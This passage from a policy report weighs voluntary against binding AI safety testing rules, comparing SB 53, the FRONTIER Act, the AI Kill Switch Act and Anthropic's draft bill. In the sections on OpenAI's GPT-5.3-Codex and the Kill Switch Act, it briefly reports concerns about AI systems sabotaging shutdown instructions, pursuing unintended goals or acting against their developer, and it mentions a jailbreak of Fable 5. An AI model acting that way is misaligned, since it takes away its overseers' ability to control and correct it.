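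The prospect of audits gave companies a reason to drop commitments they did not expect to keep. It was probably not the only reason, because American politics had also turned against fact-checking, and Meta was ending its own fact-checking programme in the United States. Even so, a voluntary text can lose some of its content just as it gains legal force. A study that began on 1 July would count only the remaining commitments, so it could find high compliance even though companies had dropped others.

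Twitter, now called X, left the code altogether in May 2023. That September, a pilot study by the company TrustLab in three EU countries found that disinformation was easier to find on X than on the five other platforms it tested. But X's new owner, Elon Musk, had already cut its moderation staff, and the same change of attitude may explain both the departure and the result. The study therefore does not show that the code had kept disinformation down on the other platforms.

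### AI developers before and after binding rules

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of either law on developers' conduct. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act, UK AISI's testing and companies' voluntary commitments. But its ratings of them are one person's judgements, and Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot establish cause and effect.

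A rough comparison is possible with the Future of Life Institute's grades, which the institute published shortly before SB 53 took effect and again six months afterwards:

| Company | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |

The scores, out of a maximum of 4.3, hardly changed. They reflect experts' opinions on many subjects that SB 53 does not cover, and the experts may have expected more of companies by July. But the scores show no sign that the law quickly changed what the leading companies do.

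These companies had less to change, because the law largely required what they already did. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that much of it reflected practices it had followed for years. Selection therefore complicates the evaluation of laws as well as voluntary promises. When legislators turn the best companies' practices into legal duties, those companies comply from the first day without changing, so any effect should show up mainly among the others.

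The evidence on the other companies is mixed. xAI published its overdue framework and its late safety report on Grok 4 in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began and shortly after it signed the safety chapter of the EU's code. The law may have prompted this, but xAI was also facing public criticism and might have published anyway. Mistral and Z.ai still had no public framework in June 2026, although their revenue may be too low for SB 53 to require one.

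Binding rules have not stopped companies from weakening their promises either. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause.

The most specific public allegation of a breach concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in the same month. OpenAI treated it as its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, alleged that at that level the framework required safeguards against a model acting on its own against its developer's wishes. It accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without them.

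OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with the law. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, which it did not believe this model could do. No court appears to have ruled on this. Under the voluntary system, the dispute could have damaged only OpenAI's reputation, but under SB 53, whether a company owes a fine can depend on how an ambiguous sentence in its own document is read.

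The European Commission had not established a breach by early December. Its requests for information about the July 2026 break-ins are a change in what regulators do, but it is too early to tell whether the requests have changed how developers test.

Researchers may eventually be able to make better comparisons. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so researchers could compare how the same company documents its older and newer models. They could also compare developers just above and below California's revenue threshold, though there may be too few of them for a reliable result. Any comparison is harder because developers faced the EU's duties, SB 53, a new American review and the sudden export controls on Anthropic all between August 2025 and August 2026.

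### Which features go with larger effects?

Voluntary programmes have discouraging results on average. According to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides of George Mason University found, across more than 30,000 firms, that participants improved their environmental performance less than non-participants did. Some individual programmes may still work well, since this result is an average.

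In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes. They found that whether participants' environmental performance improved depended on a programme's "governance quality", meaning how rigorous its internal rules and procedures were. In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) write that outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions discourage members from doing nothing after they join.

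Audits, specific targets and enforcement seem to work better together. Responsible Care added audits without specific pollution targets, and researchers found no effect. An audit can show a trade association that a member is failing, but the member has little reason to care if the association will not act.

The American nuclear industry had a stronger arrangement. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice gave its own assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His detailed case study has no comparison group, so it is better at explaining how the arrangement worked than at measuring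 its effect.

A credible threat of law also seems to matter. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviewed the research on environmental programmes and concluded that the most effective ones depended on community pressure and the threat of regulation. Even where researchers detected an effect, it was generally small, so Coglianese and Nash see voluntary programmes as at best a modest supplement to regulation.

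This evidence doesn't prove that adding audits or sanctions to a weak programme would make it work. Strict programmes may arise in industries where companies already fear regulators, and that fear could explain both the strict rules and the better results. Strict rules also discourage companies from joining. Meta, for example, refused to sign the EU's code of practice, although the AI Act still applies to it. A strict programme can therefore achieve less overall. If it led four companies to adopt three new practices each, it would produce 12 changes, fewer than an easier programme that led 15 companies to adopt one each.

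### How far the comparison with AI holds

The environmental studies depended on compulsory data. King and Lenox pointed out that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because they studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with extensive reporting rules. AI has no equivalent of the toxic emissions register. Researchers mostly have to judge AI developers by what the developers choose to publish, and environmental researchers have found that companies tend to make themselves look better than they are in voluntary reports. SB 53's compulsory summaries and incident reports may eventually help, but developers still choose most of their own tests.

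AI safety is also harder to measure than pollution. A factory emits a measurable amount of pollution each year, while a catastrophic misuse of AI may never happen even if a developer is careless. Researchers can count tests and reports, but a developer could publish more of both without becoming safer. A dozen or so frontier developers also provide far less data than 1,500 chemical firms.

The small number of developers could make voluntary rules easier to enforce. The nuclear institute also had few members, and they knew that one company's accident could damage them all. But regulation protected power companies from much of the competition that AI developers face, so a power company that spent an extra month on safety did not risk losing its customers to a rival.

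The threats also differ in how specific they are. Metal finishers could read the proposed limits on their wastewater and work out what would satisfy the regulator. The US government keeps the framework and threshold for its review of AI models secret. Developers may hand over their models for fear of another suspension like Anthropic's, but they have much less guidance on which tests to run or which risks to reduce.

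## Should governments keep guidelines voluntary, or make them law?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills that would turn parts of voluntary testing into legal duties, but Congress had passed none of them. Supporters and opponents of binding rules disagree about the cost of regulation and about whether anyone yet knows enough about testing to write it into law.

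### The case for keeping guidance voluntary

Testing methods are new, and the guidance governments have agreed on leaves out red teaming and uplift studies. A law that required today's tests could make companies spend months on measurements that researchers soon abandon, while competitors abroad released new models. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepts some legislation but wants it "light-touch". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics of a June draft bill attacked its "aggressive auditing regime".

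This is a good argument against writing a particular test into law, but a weaker one against requiring companies to run some serious test and publish the result.

Supporters of the voluntary approach also expect companies to share more with a partner than with an enforcer, because a company that fears fines might hand over only what the law requires. OpenAI gave UK AISI internal safety policies and versions of its models that lacked the usual refusals, though no law required it to.

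Aviation offers some support for this view. NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. But the waiver is valuable to pilots only because binding rules exist. The example is therefore better evidence for protecting honest reports, which a statute can do, than for having no statute.

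### The case for compulsory testing

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders in September. They argued that companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits.

Competition strengthens the case for a binding law. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all pointed to their competitors when they loosened earlier safety promises. A law that covered every American developer would remove part of that excuse. It would also reach companies that decline to volunteer, whose models may most need testing.

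Some developers want legislation too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned on 30 November that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals had a "chilly reception" outside the company.

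Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed one of the strictest versions in 2025. Their bill would make developers above a computing threshold submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The senators were pressing for a vote on their AI legislation in September 2026, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

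Opponents reply that officials could abuse the power to stop a release, and that an American law would do little about Chinese models whose weights are already public. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June makes the worry about abuse credible, because the government never published its evidence. But officials suspended Fable without a testing law, and a statute could require them to give reasons and offer a hearing.

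### Fixed duties, flexible methods

A third group would put a few lasting duties into law, such as testing for severe risks and reporting incidents, and leave the methods to guidelines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* proposes that CAISI supply "shared, respected methods" while other officials license auditors and enforce the law. Developers could then keep working with CAISI without treating it as their regulator.

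The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have established CAISI in law and had it certify the organisations that audit developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget.

Under this approach, if a statute requires only "adequate" testing, whoever writes the guideline largely decides what is adequate. If companies can ignore the guideline, they may also argue that a weaker method of their own is adequate. The EU's code of practice raises the same problems.

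### The proposals compared

Two of the four proposals below are bills in the House of Representatives. The others are a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and a plan from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | FAS plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developers; licensed assessors check the largest | Nobody before release | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | Federally funded research centres |
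| Which models | Those above 10^26 operations, with most duties for big spenders | Those that need over $100 million of computing, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Frontier models | Models in the voluntary federal review |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Yes, after an incident | Yes, if a court agrees | No new power |
| Who decides | Commerce secretary, with later court review | Homeland security secretary, with later court review | A federal judge | National security agencies, as now |
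| What the public sees | Frameworks, test results, redacted audits and final orders | Voluntary shutdown standards, but not companies' confidential reports | Developers' disclosures about testing | Criteria for choosing "trusted partners" |
| Status | In House committees | Introduced in July | Under revision | No sign of adoption |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the frontier-model provisions of their June draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the House referred it to two committees. It does not appear to have had a vote since.

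The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two main tiers. A developer counts as "large" if it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did.

A "very large" developer, meaning one that has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, must also hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The assessor must report at least every six months and cover models that the company uses only internally. The safeguards and framework are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which no benchmark alone can show.

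Developers would not need permission to release a model, but the commerce secretary could suspend one that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, using thresholds like California's. A provisional order could last 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional objections. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it.

This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export controls by citing another reason, such as espionage.

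Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the **AI Kill Switch Act** on the same day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after an incident. It does not appear to have advanced.

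The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would count unintended conduct as an incident if it killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage. It would also count a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or pursuing a goal nobody intended, even if no one was hurt. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days.

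The bill does not depend on predicting a danger correctly, which is an advantage while testing methods are immature. But under it, the government could act only after something had gone wrong.

*Politico* published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October. Under the draft, independent evaluators would check developers' models and practices, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The draft's thresholds also match California's.

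Critics attacked two features in particular: evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome checks.

The second complaint was about the court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim did find some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including stronger provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

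Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces the reply and argues that officials must be able to take a dangerous model down first and debate it afterwards. Anthropic has a direct interest in this question because the government had suspended two of its models four months earlier. The suspensions are also evidence of how officials might use such a power.

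Cimino added that the draft would not replace export controls. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. Anthropic will need to make clear in the revised text which account is right.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes improving the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 without a new law. It argues that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake, because the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it.

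Under one proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. NIST would publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, and government agencies would keep the final decision.

The centres would be independent of the companies but less independent of the government. The Defense Department sponsors several of them, and the NSA is part of that department. The published criteria would address the secrecy of the current system more directly, because an organisation that was refused access would at least know what it had to show.

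### How each would have handled Fable 5

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could have suspended Fable 5 over the reported jailbreak only after deciding, at least provisionally, that the risk was imminent and catastrophic. Anthropic would have received notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. It could then have asked for a hearing, but the secretary would have had 30 days to rule, which is longer than the 19 days the actual suspension lasted.

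Under Anthropic's draft, the model would have stayed available until a judge agreed to block it. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied, because a demonstration by researchers is not an incident. The FAS plan would have changed nothing, since it covers review before release.

### Prospects in Congress

In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were also working on a bipartisan bill. It would impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall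 out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump opposes regulation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Londono expects this to favour a modest bill.

### What would happen to state laws

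In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says no president or agency can erase such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can override state laws, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would do so.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. Hashim expects this to displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. The bill does not define "new", so a state might argue that the word excludes duties already in force.

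The effect on state rules that refer to NIST guidance would vary:

- **Frameworks.** California's and New York's requirements to describe the use of national standards would probably go. The federal bill has a similar requirement, but it mentions only "widely-accepted" approaches, so a recent NIST draft might not count.
- **Incident reports.** California would no longer need its rule that lets federal guidance replace its own reporting standards. Developers would report to the federal government, usually within 72 hours.
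- **The Texas defence.** Companies could probably still use it, because the Texas law mainly concerns intentional misconduct and the defence imposes no obligation.
- **State purchasing.** The bill expressly lets states set rules for the AI they buy, so they could still require suppliers to follow a NIST guideline.
- **Negligence.** The bill preserves generally applicable laws, so juries could probably still hear about NIST guidelines.

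The override of state law would take effect immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. Unless courts read "new" narrowly, developers could spend that year with no enforceable state or federal duty to have a framework.

Even some supporters of federal rules object to how many state laws those rules would override. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall for this reason. The draft's override would have lasted three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act's override covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

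Anthropic had asked Congress in June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). After the leak, Cimino promised to clarify that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Developers would then have to follow several sets of rules, but one weak federal decision could not lower the standard everywhere.

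### The UK's promised bill

The British government has promised since July 2024 to seek legislation on developers of the most powerful models. It made the promise in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a *Financial Times* conference that a bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and make what is now UK AISI more independent of ministers.

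Kyle thought the voluntary agreements were working, and he argued for a law to keep them in place. Ministers later delayed the bill and considered a broader one that would also cover copyright. No government bill to make the agreements binding appears to have reached Parliament by early December 2026.

A binding agreement would also need more detail than a memorandum of understanding. Parliament would have to decide which developers to cover, how early they must provide a model, and whether the institute could delay a release. If Parliament required only access, a company could hand over its model on time and release it before the testers finished.

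### When a law names a guideline that can change

Suppose Congress required developers to follow NIST's benchmark guideline, and the guideline advised ten attempts at each hacking task. If the law referred to the guideline "as amended", companies would have to follow every later version, even if NIST changed the number of attempts. Congress could instead name the version in force on a certain date, which would keep the number at ten.

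With the first option, NIST could change companies' legal duties without a vote in Congress. If NIST cut the number of attempts in a test from ten to two, the chance of detecting a dangerous ability that appears in 10% of attempts would fall from 65% to 19%. NIST could also make the test far more expensive. Political pressure on NIST adds to the risk. Some state courts also treat a state law that adopts future federal guidance as giving away the legislature's power.

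If governments make guidelines law, the text can become obsolete. A law that named the MMLU benchmark in 2020 would now require a test that barely distinguishes the leading models. This has happened in US workplace safety, where the regulator adopted many industry standards in the early 1970s and decades later still had some rules that cited editions from the 1960s.

The Defense Department has faced both problems with NIST's guideline on protecting sensitive information. Its standard contract clause required suppliers to follow the version in force when the department invited bids. In May 2024, just before NIST published a new version, the department told its contracting officers to keep using the old one. Suppliers avoided a sudden change, but their contracts required a version that NIST had since replaced.

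The FRONTIER Act does not name any guideline. A new under secretary of commerce would take public comments, set minimum requirements for frameworks through regulations, and review the rules every year. Assessors would propose their own methods when applying for a licence, and could lose it if technology made those methods obsolete. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research organisation, who argues that a law overriding state rules must at least be able to evolve. The bill meets that requirement better than Anthropic's draft does.

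But the bill would still give some guidelines legal force without the same safeguards. If the commerce secretary had published methods for judging a catastrophic risk, the secretary would have to apply them before issuing a final order. Binding the government to its own guidance would usefully protect developers, but it would also give a secretary who wanted full discretion a reason not to publish any methods.

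Licensed assessors would get stronger protection. An injured person could sue them only for wilful misconduct, and an assessor that had followed its legal duties and the under secretary's "guidelines, or recommendations" would have a complete defence. The bill requires public comment on regulations but not on guidelines, so officials could widen or narrow that defence by changing the guidelines without a vote or formal review.

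The bill is also less flexible about which models it covers. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

Legislators could treat settled and unsettled methods differently. A statute could directly require practices that are unlikely to go out of date, such as reporting uncertainty and keeping a separate set of test questions for the final result. For newer methods, it could refer to a guideline, but each new version would become binding only after the agency had taken comments and given companies, say, six months to adapt. The agency would also need a faster process for emergencies, because a flaw in a test for hacking ability could matter within days.
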